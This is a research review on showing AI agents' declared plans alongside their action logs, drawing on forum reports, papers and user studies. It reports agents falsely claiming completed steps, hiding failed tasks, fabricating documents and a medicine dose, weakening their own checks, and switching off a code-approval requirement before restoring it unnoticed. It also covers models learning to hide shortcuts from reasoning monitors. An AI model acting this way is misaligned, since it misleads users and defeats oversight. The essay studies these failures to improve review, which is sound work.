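### Steps with no work behind them

Empty steps are often easier to find than suspicious actions, because a display can count the actions under each step. An agent can easily create empty steps by marking every step complete when it stops. On ALFWorld, DeepSeek's enforced hierarchical plans averaged 13.1 steps. The agent completed an average of 10.4 and finished the whole plan in 37% of runs. If it had marked every step complete at the end, the average run would have had between two and three empty steps.

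*Plan Mode Not Fully Implementing* (2025), a report from a user of the code editor Cursor, describes the agent announcing that it had completed a plan when it had not. When the user asked it to check, it acknowledged that some tasks remained. The user told it to finish them and it reported that it had, but when asked again it said that some were still not done. The report does not show whether the agent had any reason to know that its earlier answers were wrong.

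A count of zero can also have innocent causes. The attachment rule may have put the work under a different step, or a second agent may have done it and recorded it in a separate log. A step such as "Decide whether to change settings.py" may need no action at all. A step may also have become unnecessary, for instance if an existing test already reproduced the bug. The agent may then have ticked it because the planning tool had no status for a cancelled step.

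The opposite error, missing a step that was not done, is harder to notice. If the agent had only opened the test file while "Write a test" was in progress, the display would show one action under that step, and the warning would disappear even though the test did not exist. To catch this, a program has to check for the right kind of action, such as creating a test and running it. Even people find it difficult to judge whether an agent kept to its plan. Two people who independently judged 100 ALFWorld runs had an agreement of only 0.35 on the kappa scale. The verifier that Oota and colleagues built agreed with each of them about as well (0.31 and 0.34). A label such as "no matching action found" is therefore safer than "not done".

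### How a plan becomes outdated

The simplest cause is that the agent changes its approach and doesn't update the list. It may discover that the login bug is in another file, abandon its patch and start again there while the list still shows "Patch the code" as in progress. Each decision may be sensible, and nothing in the work forces the agent to revise the plan.

During a long run, the agent may also lose track of the plan. When the software compresses the conversation into a summary, the summary may leave out a step or record its status wrongly. The agent then continues from the summary while the user still sees the original list. If a new agent takes over and the old one never ticked off its finished steps, the new agent can't tell from the list which steps are done. A user in the forum thread *Cursor keeps ignoring its own To-Do list* (2025) wanted to give an unfinished plan to a new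 agent after the first one ran out of tokens, but could not see how the new agent would know where to start.

Sometimes the agent cannot update the plan. A user may approve a plan in one mode and then start the work in another that lacks the planning tool. The plan stays on the screen and looks like a live progress report, but it only records what the user approved. This is more likely now that Codex and newer Claude models run without their planning tools by default.

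### Cursor's to-do lists

Cursor has a planning mode in which the agent writes a plan with a to-do list, and the user presses a Build button to start the work. In October and November 2025, several users reported on the company's forum that the lists did not reflect the agent's progress. In *Plan mode does not finalize the to-do list* (2025), a user had asked for a website's landing page. The agent carried out the whole plan, but the lists in the chat and in the plan file did not change. Cursor had switched to its ordinary agent mode, where the agent couldn't open the plan file. When the user switched back to planning mode and asked the agent to finish the list, it said that it had done so, but the list on the screen still didn't change.

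Users described other versions of the problem. One list grew past 60 items because the agent kept adding tasks and never returned to tick them off. Another user said that the model sometimes ticked everything just before the chat ended. *Plan mode - ToDo list does not update* (2025) describes an agent that would rewrite a plan's text when the user asked for changes but leave the to-do list unchanged. In *Cursor does not use a to-do list* (2025), the agent ignored the existing tasks, created blank ones and marked those complete. Attachment by time would have produced a useless grouping in any of these cases.

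Some of these problems come from the software around the model, so an agent can send the right update and still leave the user with an outdated plan. *In plan mode, models cannot seem to update todo list properly* (2025) first reports that the agent could add steps but apparently not remove them, then adds that it might be removing them without the screen showing the change. A user in *Latest update broke Plan TODOs* traced a later fault to the planning tool, which was trying to write to a file that did not exist because it had the wrong name.

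Cursor's staff acknowledged the 2025 faults and said the team was investigating. The forum automatically closed several of the threads after 22 or 90 days without a reply, so a closed thread doesn't mean Cursor fixed the problem. In version 2.2, Cursor began saving plans as ordinary files by default, which lets users correct them by hand and should make it harder for an agent to lose access to them. But in versions 2.2.44 and 2.3.8, some users found their to-do lists missing or got a second plan file when they requested a change. Staff said they were fixing errors in version 2.3.9.

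Users kept reporting related problems in 2026. In February, *Can't toggle to-do staus within a plan* (2026) reported that a task marked complete by hand went back to pending after two seconds, and that an update didn't help. In April, *Plan mode "Build" button doesn't update to "Built" after implementation* (2026) reported that a plan did not show as built after the agent had carried it out. Staff replied that this was expected, because Cursor tracks completion only in the session where the user pressed Build. By June, *"Parallel Build" runs finish subagent work but parent never marks plan todos complete* had reported that tasks stayed unticked after several agents had finished them in parallel.

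Cursor therefore repaired part of the system, but none of these threads confirms a general fix. They also can't show how common the faults were, because people whose lists worked had no reason to post.

### Keeping old versions of the plan

An interface can avoid some of this confusion by saving every version of the plan, along with the number of the last action before each change. The agent only has to send its usual updates. Codex's tool already sends the complete list each time, so the interface can keep the old copy when it replaces the list on the screen. But an agent that ticks off ten steps one at a time sends at least ten lists, which can fill the history with trivial versions. It makes more sense to count a new version only when the agent adds, removes, rewords or reorders a step.

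Suppose that the login-bug agent had been more careful. It skipped "Write a test" without ticking it, and after the tests failed for the second time, it decided that the failing test was outdated and revised its plan. The interface could show the differences:

| Version 1, before action 1 | Version 2, after action 7 | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Find the cause | Find the cause | none |
| Write a test that reproduces the bug | – | removed |
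| Patch the code | Patch the code | none |
| Run the tests | Run the tests | none |
| – | Skip the outdated test | added |
| – | Commit | added |

A reader can now see that the agent gave up on one test and decided to disable another after it had failed twice. The final plan alone would show neither fact. The main drawback is that the reader has more to read, especially if the agent often rewords its steps. If steps have no IDs, the interface could use a language model to judge whether a step is new or only reworded, but a mistake might hide a real change.

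Plan versions also let the display distinguish a replaced step from an empty or failed one. If the agent openly drops "Write a test" because it has learned something, the display should mark that step as replaced. An evaluator can then compare each action with the plan in force at the time. For the login bug, this reduces the alignment cost from 4 to 1, because the only remaining mismatch is the unplanned package installation.

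But the agent has done the same ten things. It improved its score by adding the disabled test to the plan, the same loophole that let sequential plans reach 100% adherence. An evaluator should therefore also report adherence to the original plan and the number of revisions. If the two adherence scores differ widely, a reviewer should look at what changed, though the gap doesn't show whether the changes were justified.

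None of this works if the agent can revise its plan retroactively. If it sent version 2 after the commit, the final list would look the same, but it would describe work already done while appearing to be a plan. The interface should let the agent change only steps it has not begun. It should keep completed steps as they were and record any correction separately, for example "marked complete after action 3, reopened after action 7". The interface has to enforce these rules because the model could easily break an instruction by accident.

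Keeping the past fixed has a drawback too, because wrong ticks and abandoned steps stay in the record. If they also stay in the current list, users will have the same trouble as the Cursor user who could add steps but not remove them and no longer knew what pressing Build would do. The current plan should contain only the steps that still apply, with older versions one click away. If the agent has no tool for updating the plan, the interface should label the list "approved plan" and leave out the progress marks.

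## When the agent's account of its actions is false

An unfaithful statement is wrong from the start, unlike a plan that was accurate when written but later went out of date. The purpose or result that the agent gives doesn't match its reasons or what it did. The agent may have misread an error message without meaning to mislead anyone. Some researchers call such statements deception, but their experiments rarely test for intent.

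### Three kinds of false account

An agent can give a false purpose, misdescribe an action, or claim to have finished work that it hasn't. All three could happen in the login-bug run.

| Kind | Example | What the log shows |
|---|---|---|
| False purpose | The agent writes that it skipped the failing test because the test was outdated, when it only wanted a clean result | That the agent skipped the test, but not why |
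| Misdescribed action | The agent labels the edit that skips the test "Run the tests" | An edit, which contradicts the label |
| False completion | The agent ticks "Write a test that reproduces the bug" | No action that wrote such a test |

An observer can often catch a misdescribed action by opening the group and reading the command. This is harder when the command only runs a script. If the agent writes cleanup.py early in the run and executes it an hour later, the later log entry is a single line, and the observer has to go back to the earlier entry to learn what the script deletes.

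Users can catch some false completion claims by checking the log, such as when an agent reports passing tests but never ran any. Other false claims are consistent with the log. Suppose an agent tests an old copy of the project, sees every test pass, and reports that logins work, when they are broken in the current version. The log shows the tests passing, so only someone who tries to log in will discover the problem.

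False claims about an agent's purpose are the hardest to detect, because the log doesn't record the agent's reasons. If the agent writes out its reasoning in enough detail, an observer can check one part against another, as a study of poker-playing models did for thousands of decisions.

### Stated decisions in a poker simulator

Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, had language models play Texas Hold'em against each other. Poker is useful here because a program can estimate the odds and calculate a reasonable move for every decision, which provides a fixed standard of comparison. In one version, the model reasoned in writing, stated its decision on a separate line (such as "DECISION: call"), and then sent the move in a format the simulator could execute.

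Wang compared the decision with the move using two programs, which gave very different results. One read the decision from the separate line, which acts as an explicit tag. The other searched the model's prose for phrases such as "should raise" or "best to call" and took the last one as the decision.

| Model | Mismatch, from prose | Replies with a readable decision in prose | Mismatch, from tag | Replies with a readable tag |
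|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 26.4% | 51% | 0.7% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 22.0% | 76% | 1.8% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | not meaningful | under 1% | 1.4% | 62% |

Most of the apparent unfaithfulness came from how the program parsed the prose. A player thinking through a hand mentions several moves. If a model wrote "I should raise, although against a more cautious player it would be best to call", the program would record a decision to call and count the raise that followed as a mismatch.

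An interface can make the same mistake when it extracts an agent's plan from ordinary text. An agent might write, "I could write a test first, but the cause is clear, so I'll patch the code." A program that misreads this could list "Write a test" as a step, find no matching action and report an empty step, even though the agent had said it would not write one. Before a reviewer calls an agent's account false, they should check that the agent actually gave that account.

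The low mismatch rates don't mean that agents reliably follow their plans. In Wang's test, the model stated its decision in the same reply as the move, whereas an agent may write a plan dozens of actions before it reaches the last step. The result is encouraging for attachment by label, where an agent would name the step as it takes each action, but it is little evidence about attachment by time. Even for labels the evidence is limited, because the tag named only the move, and a move such as "call" is much easier to state correctly than a purpose such as "find the cause".

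### When the decision doesn't follow from the reasoning

The link between the models' reasoning and their decisions was weaker. To test it, Wang had each model write down its equity (its estimated chance of winning), the pot odds, a rule for choosing a move, and its decision. The pot odds are the amount a player must add to stay in the hand, as a share of the pot after adding it.

```
pot odds = amount to call / (pot + amount to call)

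fold   if equity < pot odds
raise  if equity > pot odds + 0.05
call   otherwise
```

In one hand, Claude Haiku 4.5 put its equity at 0.42 and the pot odds at 0.167. The rule required a raise because 0.42 is well above the threshold of 0.217. The model had just written out the rule correctly, but it called, explaining that its hand was too marginal to raise.

Haiku made 218 errors of this kind in 1,928 decisions (about 11%), while its move differed from its tagged decision less than 1% of the time. It also made mistakes that involved no inconsistency. Among the decisions that differed from the reference move and in which all four lines were readable, 38% had a badly wrong equity estimate, 33% misapplied the rule and 29% were close calls.

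In 99.5% of the misapplications, the rule called for a raise and Haiku did something more cautious. If the model had just been bad at comparing numbers, it should have erred in both directions. When Wang told Haiku to apply the rule mechanically and add no caveats, misapplications fell from 13.9% of decisions to 6.8%, so a general preference for caution probably explains many of them. DeepSeek-Reasoner misapplied the rule in only 3.1% of its decisions, which suggests that the problem varies a lot between models.

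In these cases, the model's stated rule did not determine its decision. This is close to a false purpose, although Haiku often revealed the competing consideration in its explanation. A reader could spot the contradiction by reading the whole reply, but would be misled by the numbers and the rule alone. Wang could detect the contradiction automatically because the model had to put its premises in a fixed format, and a premise like "0.42 is greater than 0.217" is much easier to check than "the test is outdated".

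### Mismatches on phone screens

Mismatches between reasoning and action appear to be more common, and more useful as a warning, when an agent operates a phone. *Scaling, Benchmarking, and Reasoning of Vision-Language Agents for Mobile GUI Navigation* (Qu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined 10,000 steps by GUI-Owl-7B, a small model trained to use apps. At each step, the model saw a screen from a task that a person had completed, wrote its reasoning and chose an action. The step counted as successful if the action matched the person's.

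To judge whether GUI-Owl's reasoning agreed with its action at a given step, the researchers gave the reasoning to three other models. Each model chose an action 32 times, and its most frequent choice became its vote. The researchers counted the step as consistent if the majority vote matched GUI-Owl's action.

| | Consistent steps | Inconsistent steps |
|---|---|---|
| Successful | 5,531 | 456 |
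| Unsuccessful | 1,976 | 2,037 |
| Success rate | 73.7% | 18.3% |

An inconsistent step was therefore about a quarter as likely to succeed as a consistent one. About one in four steps were inconsistent, far more than the 1–2% in the poker study. Part of the difference may again come from how inconsistency was measured, because the judges had to infer the intended action from free text. On 648 steps the researchers had checked by hand, the voting method was right about 90% of the time, so a fair number of the 2,493 steps labeled inconsistent may be false alarms. But they can't all be false alarms, because the label was strongly associated with failure.

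The association doesn't show that inconsistency causes failure, since a confusing screen could cause both. Sometimes the inconsistency is the failure itself, as when the model decides to press Send but taps the wrong place. Of 108 inconsistent cases that Qu and colleagues examined, 40 had the wrong target and 66 had the wrong type of action. The method may also be biased. The judges are capable phone agents, so they may have inferred the correct action when GUI-Owl's reasoning was vague, which would make correct steps look more consistent.

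The cause of a mismatch may not matter much to a reviewer. A step whose action differs from its stated intention deserves a closer look even if the agent was not trying to hide anything. Agreement between the two is a weaker sign that the step succeeded, since about a quarter of the consistent steps also failed.

### Agents that hide a failed task

False completion claims are easier to study, because researchers can give an agent a task that it can't complete and see what it reports. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, built 200 such tasks, divided among five types. They borrowed the idea of upward deception from research on organizations, where subordinates sometimes conceal bad news from their superiors. If Φ is 1 for a successful task and 0 for a failed one, they define upward deception as:

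```
Φ(final report, goal) > Φ(action log, goal)
```

The agent's account counts as false only when it indicates success and the log shows failure. This definition doesn't consider what the agent believed or intended.

The researchers disabled file-reading tools, supplied documents that lacked the answer, or asked for impossible downloads. In one type of task, the agent couldn't open the requested file, but a readable file with a similar name was in the same folder. GPT-5 judged whether each agent's final response disclosed the problem. The table gives the share of tasks in which the agent didn't disclose the problem or, in the similar-file tasks, used the other file's contents without saying so.

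| Obstacle | Average of 11 models | Lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|
| The file-reading tool is broken | 62.5% | 27.5–97.5% |
| The file doesn't contain the answer | 76.4% | 55.0–90.0% |
| Only a similarly named file is readable | 53.6% | 2.5–90.0% |
| The agent has no download tool | 72.0% | 30.0–97.5% |
| The file to download does not exist | 58.4% | 0–82.5% |

(The paper gives an average of 60.7% for the last row, but its results for the individual models average 58.4%.)

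In some download tasks, the agent wrote the missing document itself, saved it under the requested name and presented it as the real one. This happened in 22% of tasks where the agent had no download tool and in about 45% of tasks where the file did not exist. Some agents then read the invented document and analyzed it. In other cases, the log contained a line such as "Dose found: None", but the agent then gave the user a specific dose of a medicine.

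These rates depend on what the researchers counted as deception. They counted an agent as deceptive if it answered a question from its own knowledge without naming the source, even if the answer was correct. Most people would consider this failure to disclose less serious than inventing medical records. The researchers were lenient about fabricated files, counting an agent as honest if the file contained any hint that it was synthetic. GPT-5 often fabricated files but labelled them, so its fabrication rate was only 5% when it had no download tool and zero when the file did not exist. It still failed to report the missing tool in 72.5% of the tasks without a download tool.

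The wording of the task strongly affected how often agents hid failures. Many instructions required an answer in a fixed format, such as one choice from a list. Guo and colleagues removed this requirement for three of the models that had hidden failures most often. The rate fell from 87.5% to 47.5% for one version of DeepSeek, from 95% to 72.5% for Kimi-k2 and from 87.5% to 52.5% for GLM-4.5. A rigid format may leave the agent no obvious place to report that it failed. If so, a checklist with no "failed" status could have a similar effect. The experiment didn't involve checklists, but adding the status would take a developer very little work.

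Telling the same three models not to guess and to report anything unusual also lowered the rates on file-reading tasks, from 63.8% to 25%, from 83.3% to 50%, and from 77.5% to 30%. The paper calls this a limited improvement, which seems too harsh, though 25–50% is still far too high for anyone relying on the reports. All eleven models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may behave differently.

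### False claims in ordinary work

Every task in that experiment was impossible to complete as requested, so its rates don't measure how often agents make false claims in normal use. A separate analysis of 8,600 real coding sessions, drawn from a public collection and the researchers' own work, gives a better idea. A language model read each transcript, listed what the agent had told the user, and looked for evidence in the recorded commands and results. A claim counted against the agent if the transcript contradicted it, or if the agent said it had verified something it had never checked. A second model then challenged every case the first had rated severe.

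In about 1.8% of sessions, the agent severely overstated its success, meaning that its false claim was blatant or had serious consequences. This figure excludes milder exaggerations. In one session, the agent was supposed to ask the user about a product's design, but the question tool was broken and returned an empty reply 16 times. The agent invented an answer each time and saved it as the user's decision. The user later asked where those decisions had come from.

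Milder cases can be difficult to classify. Another agent added a link to a website's menu, published the change and listed the link under "Verified working", although the page was behind a login and the agent had never seen it. The link probably worked, and the agent had good reason to think so, but it had not verified this.

The researchers warn that the results can't rank the models, because the models did different kinds of work. Omissions were hard to detect because the judge had to search an entire transcript to confirm that something was missing. The real rate of misleading reports could therefore be higher than the measured rate, though the judge's errors could have made the measured rate too high or too low.

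*Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue begun for a risk report covering February and March 2026, lists 44 cases in which an agent clearly acted against its user's intentions, but it does not measure how often this happens. Eighteen cases came from the compilers' own tests, 24 from public documents (mostly Anthropic's reports on its models), and two from companies that shared them anonymously. The compilers chose the most interesting of their own cases after a quick review and included public cases only if they were described in enough detail. Anthropic is therefore prominent in the list mostly because it published so much.

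In 25 of the cases, the agent exceeded its task and took some step to conceal what it had done. In five, its concealment could have fooled a user who looked more closely. No agent in the catalogue effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from its log, and the compilers conclude that routine monitoring could have caught every case. This is encouraging for anyone who relies on action logs, but the catalogue includes only incidents that someone discovered, and the compilers acknowledge that companies may have missed or withheld more serious ones.

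Agents in the 8,600 coding sessions sometimes weakened the checks on their own work, with severe cases in 1.9% of sessions. Nearly half of the severe cases came from a single user, possibly because that user's unusually detailed review rules gave the agents more to break.

### Training on the account that people read

Developers might train agents to give better accounts of their actions. This can backfire if the training penalizes an agent for admitting to bad behaviour, because the agent can avoid the penalty by not admitting it.

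Researchers have seen this happen with the reasoning that models write before answering. *CoT Monitoring*, a 2025 paper from OpenAI, found that a second model could catch more misbehaviour by reading this reasoning than by looking only at actions and outputs. Training the agent on the second model's judgements improved the agent at first, but with enough training pressure it learned to hide its intentions. In *The Most Forbidden Technique*, the commentator thezvi concludes that developers should train a model on its final output and never on the text they use to check for misbehaviour.

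Google later broke this rule by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. A shortcut is a way to get a good score without doing the task properly, as when the login-bug agent skipped a test to get its tests to pass. The share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention in its reasoning rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

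Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes further details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less common in the model's reasoning, while features of its solutions that suggest shortcuts became 26% more common. If those features fairly reflect the number of shortcuts, a model that began by taking 100 shortcuts and leaving 11 unmentioned would have ended by taking 126 and leaving about 46 unmentioned. Someone monitoring only the reasoning would have thought the model was improving while its behaviour got worse.

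In a comparable run after Google hid the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed about the same. This makes it more likely that the penalty, rather than training in general, caused the change. But the evidence comes from a small run that Google did not use for any released model, and the model still mentioned most of its shortcuts at the end.

The result applies to declared plans only by analogy. Google's penalty applied to reasoning the model wrote while working out an answer, whereas an agent writes a plan partly for its user. None of these studies trained an agent on its displayed plan and measured whether the plan became less honest. The effect could be weaker, because a user can compare a plan with the log, and training could use that comparison to penalize false claims. It could be stronger for plans written only for display, because mistakes in them don't hurt the agent's work.

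How accurately an agent reports its actions would depend largely on what its training rewards. If users give higher ratings to tidy plans with every step ticked, an agent may learn to tick every step, even those it didn't complete. A penalty for unplanned actions could teach it to write vague steps, such as "Resolve remaining issues", that cover almost anything. Rewarding an agent for reporting a failed step would be safer, as long as a reported failure never scores higher than a success.

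### When a harmful action looks routine

A false tick can't mislead a segmenter directly, but a segmenter interprets an action partly by what such actions usually mean, and a harmful action can look ordinary. When the agents that Guo and colleagues tested invented a document, their logs contained a web search, a new file and an analysis of that file. A segmenter could reasonably label this "research policy report". To find the problem, it would have to detect that the file's text came from the agent, not a website. The similarly named file is even harder to catch, because reading a file is one of an agent's most common actions, and only the user's request shows that it was the wrong one.

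The order of the actions can also make them look harmless. In one of the coding sessions, a project required another person's approval before anyone could add code to its main version. The agent switched off this requirement, added its own code and switched the requirement back on. Anyone who checked the project's settings afterwards would have found them unchanged. A segmenter might label the sequence "merge changes", which is accurate but omits the one thing a reviewer needed to know, that the agent bypassed the approval requirement.

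Giving the segmenter the agent's written reasoning would sometimes help, since agents often mention what they are about to do, and the OpenAI paper found this text more revealing than actions alone. But the segmenter would then be reading the agent's own account. If the agent had written that the approval rule was "temporarily blocking a routine update", the segmenter might repeat that description in its label, and the reader could not tell that it came from the agent.

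## What people catch when they review grouped actions

A misleading label does little harm if the reader opens the group and notices the problem. The closest evidence on whether people do this comes from three studies of Magentic-UI, which collapses an agent's actions under the steps of its plan. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran each study with 12 employees of a large technology company who all had some experience with agents.

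### Small errors in a long record

In the first study, participants ran three web tasks at once and could edit the plan, watch the browser or take over from the agent. The person and the agent together got the wrong result in 1 of 9 pizza orders, 5 of 10 recipe searches and 10 of 12 price comparisons, excluding attempts that ran out of time or hit technical faults.

In the failed pizza order, a participant had added garlic puffs and fries. According to the log, the agent had put three items in the cart, and the participant believed this, but the cart held only two. Regrouping the log would not have helped, because the entry was false. The participant could have found the error only by looking at the browser.

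The price comparison task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. In six runs the agent couldn't find the youth price, so it estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them got the right answer. A plan step such as "find the ticket prices" would fit whether the agent found the price or estimated it, so a reader would have to open the step to find out which.

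Some people noticed a warning sign and carried on anyway. One saw that the agent was not on the aquarium's official website and said, "I'm just gonna trust it." Many looked mainly at the final answer, or opened the record only when the answer seemed odd. This saves time, but people who review this way will miss wrong answers that look plausible.

### When a reasonable process hides a wrong answer

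For the second study, the researchers prepared three kinds of summary by hand. A flowchart showed the agent's main actions in order. A cited summary explained the answer in prose, with links to screenshots. A specification listed the requirements for a correct answer and the assumptions the agent had made. Participants reviewed finished runs and could open the full Magentic-UI record.

| Summary | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time on wrong answers |
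|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% (9 of 23) | 92% (11 of 12) | 427 seconds |
| Cited summary | 52% (12 of 23) | 83% (10 of 12) | 294 seconds |
| Requirements and assumptions | 65% (15 of 23) | 100% (12 of 12) | 542 seconds |

The gap between 39% and 65% is only six judgements. Each summary also had its own set of tasks, so the flowchart may have had the harder ones. People spent almost two minutes longer on wrong answers with the specification than with the flowchart, which could explain some of the specification's advantage.

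Participants' written comments are more informative than the percentages. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. One did so because the steps the agent had taken from its plan seemed logical. But an agent can visit the right website, look for the right price and still misread it. If sensible steps are about as common in failed runs as in successful ones, they are weak evidence that the answer is right.

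Reviewing the process helps when the process is at fault. One participant caught an error by noticing that the agent had never checked whether a reviewer had children, which the task required. A declared grouping should make this kind of omission easy to spot if the reader knows what the plan should contain, but it is likely to be much worse at exposing a bad action inside a sensible step.

Inferred groupings may have the same weakness, since segment names also describe a process. "Inspect login code" followed by "Edit session expiry" sounds like competent work whether or not the edit is correct. People caught the fewest errors with the flowchart, which was closer to an inferred grouping than to a checklist because its boxes showed what the agent had done. This is only weak evidence, because the researchers made the flowchart by hand and it did not segment the whole log.

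Removing the process caused a different problem. With the specification, one participant found the context "very torn apart", and another couldn't fit the separate requirements into a decision. Participants went back to the full record eight times with the specification, four times with the flowchart and twice with the cited summary. They ranked the full record best for checking an answer, although on average they liked it least. They seem to have wanted the process available without reading all of it.

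Three participants in the first study also asked to see more clearly what had changed when the agent revised its plan. In an Apple study described in 9to5Mac's *Apple study looks into how people expect to interact with AI agents*, 20 people worked with what they thought was an agent, but a researcher in the next room was operating it and deliberately making some mistakes. When the supposed agent departed from the plan without clearly saying so, participants told it to pause and ask. They could object only to departures they noticed, which is a good reason for an interface to point out changes to the plan.

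### Faster and more confident, but no more accurate

The third study, with 12 new participants, compared a copy of the Magentic-UI display with a new interface that linked each requirement and assumption to the relevant part of the record. Every participant judged four runs with each interface, two with right answers and two with wrong ones. The researchers balanced the tasks between the interfaces.

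They reported the differences as Hedges' g, which expresses the gap between two averages in standard deviations (a measure of how much individual results vary):

```
g = J × (average with new interface − average with old interface) / s
```

Here s is the standard deviation of the two sets of results combined, and J, which is slightly below 1, corrects for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. When people caught an error, they took 271 seconds on average with the old interface and 230 with the new one. The standard deviation was about 62 seconds, so g is 0.97 × (230 − 271) / 62, or about −0.65.

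| | Old interface | New interface | g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Time taken when people caught an error | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Confidence when they missed one (1–7) | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

The interval for time includes zero, so the speed gain may be due to chance. The interval for confidence only just excludes zero.

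The small improvement in accuracy amounts to two more correct judgements out of 48, and it came from rejecting fewer right answers, not from catching more errors. The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface, and that they rejected two right answers with the old interface and none with the new one. With the new interface, people who missed an error were slightly more confident (4.8) than those who caught one (4.2) or correctly accepted a right answer (4.7).

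Green ticks may have contributed to this. The researchers ticked each requirement according to the agent's own record, so if the agent had falsely recorded a requirement as met, the new interface showed a tick beside it. A checklist built on a declared plan misleads users in the same way when the agent ticks a step it never carried out. Participants also tended to check the parts that were easy to verify, such as arithmetic, and miss errors elsewhere.

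The comparison has two other weaknesses. Participants could use the web freely, and many did the task themselves, which would have reduced any difference between the interfaces. With only 24 wrong answers per interface, the study would probably have missed any improvement smaller than a rise in the detection rate from 54% to nearly 90%, so it can't rule out a moderate benefit.

### Letting people edit the plan

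Participants in the two later Magentic-UI studies saw only finished runs. Dhanorkar and colleagues distinguish this kind of review from planning jointly with an agent and from monitoring it while it works. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested both joint planning and monitoring with 248 people recruited online.

An agent running on GPT-3.5-turbo, now an old model, wrote a plan for each of six everyday tasks and carried it out in a simulation. One group of participants only watched. A second could edit the plan, a third could correct each action, and a fourth could do both. The researchers chose three tasks where the agent's plan was flawed and three where it was correct. They asked participants whether they trusted the plan to produce the right result.

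The trust figures in the table come from the two groups that couldn't edit the plan, because everyone in those groups judged the same plan.

| Task | Agent's plan | People who trusted it | Correct results, no involvement | Correct results, involvement in both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | flawed | 84% | 0% | 13% |
| Repay a credit card | flawed | 84% | 78% | 75% |
| Book a TV repair | flawed | 94% | 44% | 52% |
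| Set an alarm | correct | 96% | 95% | 82% |
| Book flights | correct | 85% | 98% | 90% |
| Plan a trip | correct | 81% | 6% | 22% |

On average, about 87% of these people trusted a plan, whether it was flawed or correct. Some of the trust in flawed plans was reasonable, since the credit-card plan usually worked even though at least one of its steps didn't match the correct action. But 84% trusted the currency plan, which never worked without help. That plan put two transactions into one step, and the software carried out only one action per step, so the agent always skipped a transaction. Participants could have spotted this because a tutorial had explained the format.

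In the trip example, by contrast, the plan was correct, but the agent usually chose an itinerary that conflicted with the request. A reviewer who checked only the plan would have found nothing wrong. Across the experiment, about a third of runs with a high-quality plan still ended in a wrong result.

Letting people edit plans improved the flawed currency plan a little but made all three correct plans worse on average. Letting them correct actions significantly improved results for the trip task. Averaged over all six tasks, the fully automatic group got 54% of results right and the fully involved group got 56%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Involvement also increased people's workload and lowered their confidence, and it didn't make them better at telling good plans from bad ones.

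Each step in this experiment led to one action, so participants never had to look inside a group. A coding agent may take 50 actions under a single step like "Patch the code", which should make bad execution harder to spot than it was here.

### What raises trust and what catches errors

Announcing steps can make people trust an agent more even when its work is the same. Kirmayr, Wennmacher and colleagues (2026), in *What Are You Doing?*, tested two versions of an in-car voice assistant with 45 employees of a car company, using a mock-up car. One version announced its planned steps and the result of each. The other briefly acknowledged the request, then stayed silent until it had finished. Requests took either 26 or 45 seconds in both versions.

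Participants thought the version that announced its steps was faster (an effect of 1.01 on a scale similar to Hedges' g). They also rated it higher on user experience (0.54) and trust (0.38), and reported a slightly lower workload (−0.26). Because the researchers had scripted every response, the extra trust can't have come from better work. The experiment didn't test whether people could spot errors, so it doesn't show that the trust was misplaced.

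In interviews, participants said they wanted the assistant to say less as it proved reliable, and more when a request was new, ambiguous or risky. This is sensible if users can tell when the assistant has failed. If they miss many of its errors, it will seem more reliable than it is, and the interface will start hiding detail too soon.

A recent programming experiment suggests that people miss many errors. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed short Python tasks with a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a silent defect, which broke a requirement but passed the automatic checks. Participants fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases. In 34 of the other 43, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

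The time participants spent was a better sign of whether they resolved a silent defect than their confidence was. They spent 10.8 minutes on average when they resolved one and 5.8 minutes when they didn't. Some of the extra time must have gone into repairing the code, so the difference does not show that slower review alone would catch more defects.

A visible failure also seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. Right after a task with an obvious error, participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects. When a task with correct code came between the two, they resolved 1 of 11. The samples are small, but designers probably shouldn't rely on one red warning to keep readers alert for the rest of a long log.

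Interfaces can easily highlight errors that a tool reports. *VibeTrace*, a visual display of coding-agent logs presented in *From Watching to Steering* (2026), marked three such errors in red, and a user found them and worked out why the agent had failed to build a web page. The disabled test in the login-bug example would not be marked, because skipping the test made the error message disappear.

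### The missing comparison

No published study appears to have tested whether people catch different errors when the same runs are grouped by the agent's declared plan or by independent segmentation. The closest experiments compare other displays or measure other outcomes.

In *AgentGUI*, Zhao, Sohn and colleagues (2026) had eight people use two interfaces to answer questions about agent runs. With the new interface, they took 90 seconds per question instead of 145, and accuracy rose from 80% to 93%, though one very low score with the older interface accounts for part of that gain. Participants had to find specific information, such as how the agent had spent its time, so they knew what to look for, whereas a reviewer searching for an unknown error does not.

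Suh and colleagues compared a tree of the paths an agent had pursued, postponed or rejected with an ordinary chat window holding the same information. The 14 participants gave the tree a median rating of 6.0 out of 7 for making decisions clear, against 3.8 for the chat, and all but one reported a lower workload with the tree. The researchers planted no errors, so the ratings don't show whether the tree would help people catch more errors. In the researchers' earlier interviews, one person had confirmed that an agent followed its plan but later discovered that a mistake in carrying it out had affected the result.

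A direct test would start with real runs by an agent that declared a plan. Researchers would make two versions of each run, one clean and one with a single planted error, and keep the log, files and final answer consistent within each version. The declared grouping would come from the agent's status changes, and the inferred grouping from a segmenter that could not see the plan. Participants would review some runs with each grouping and others with both shown together.

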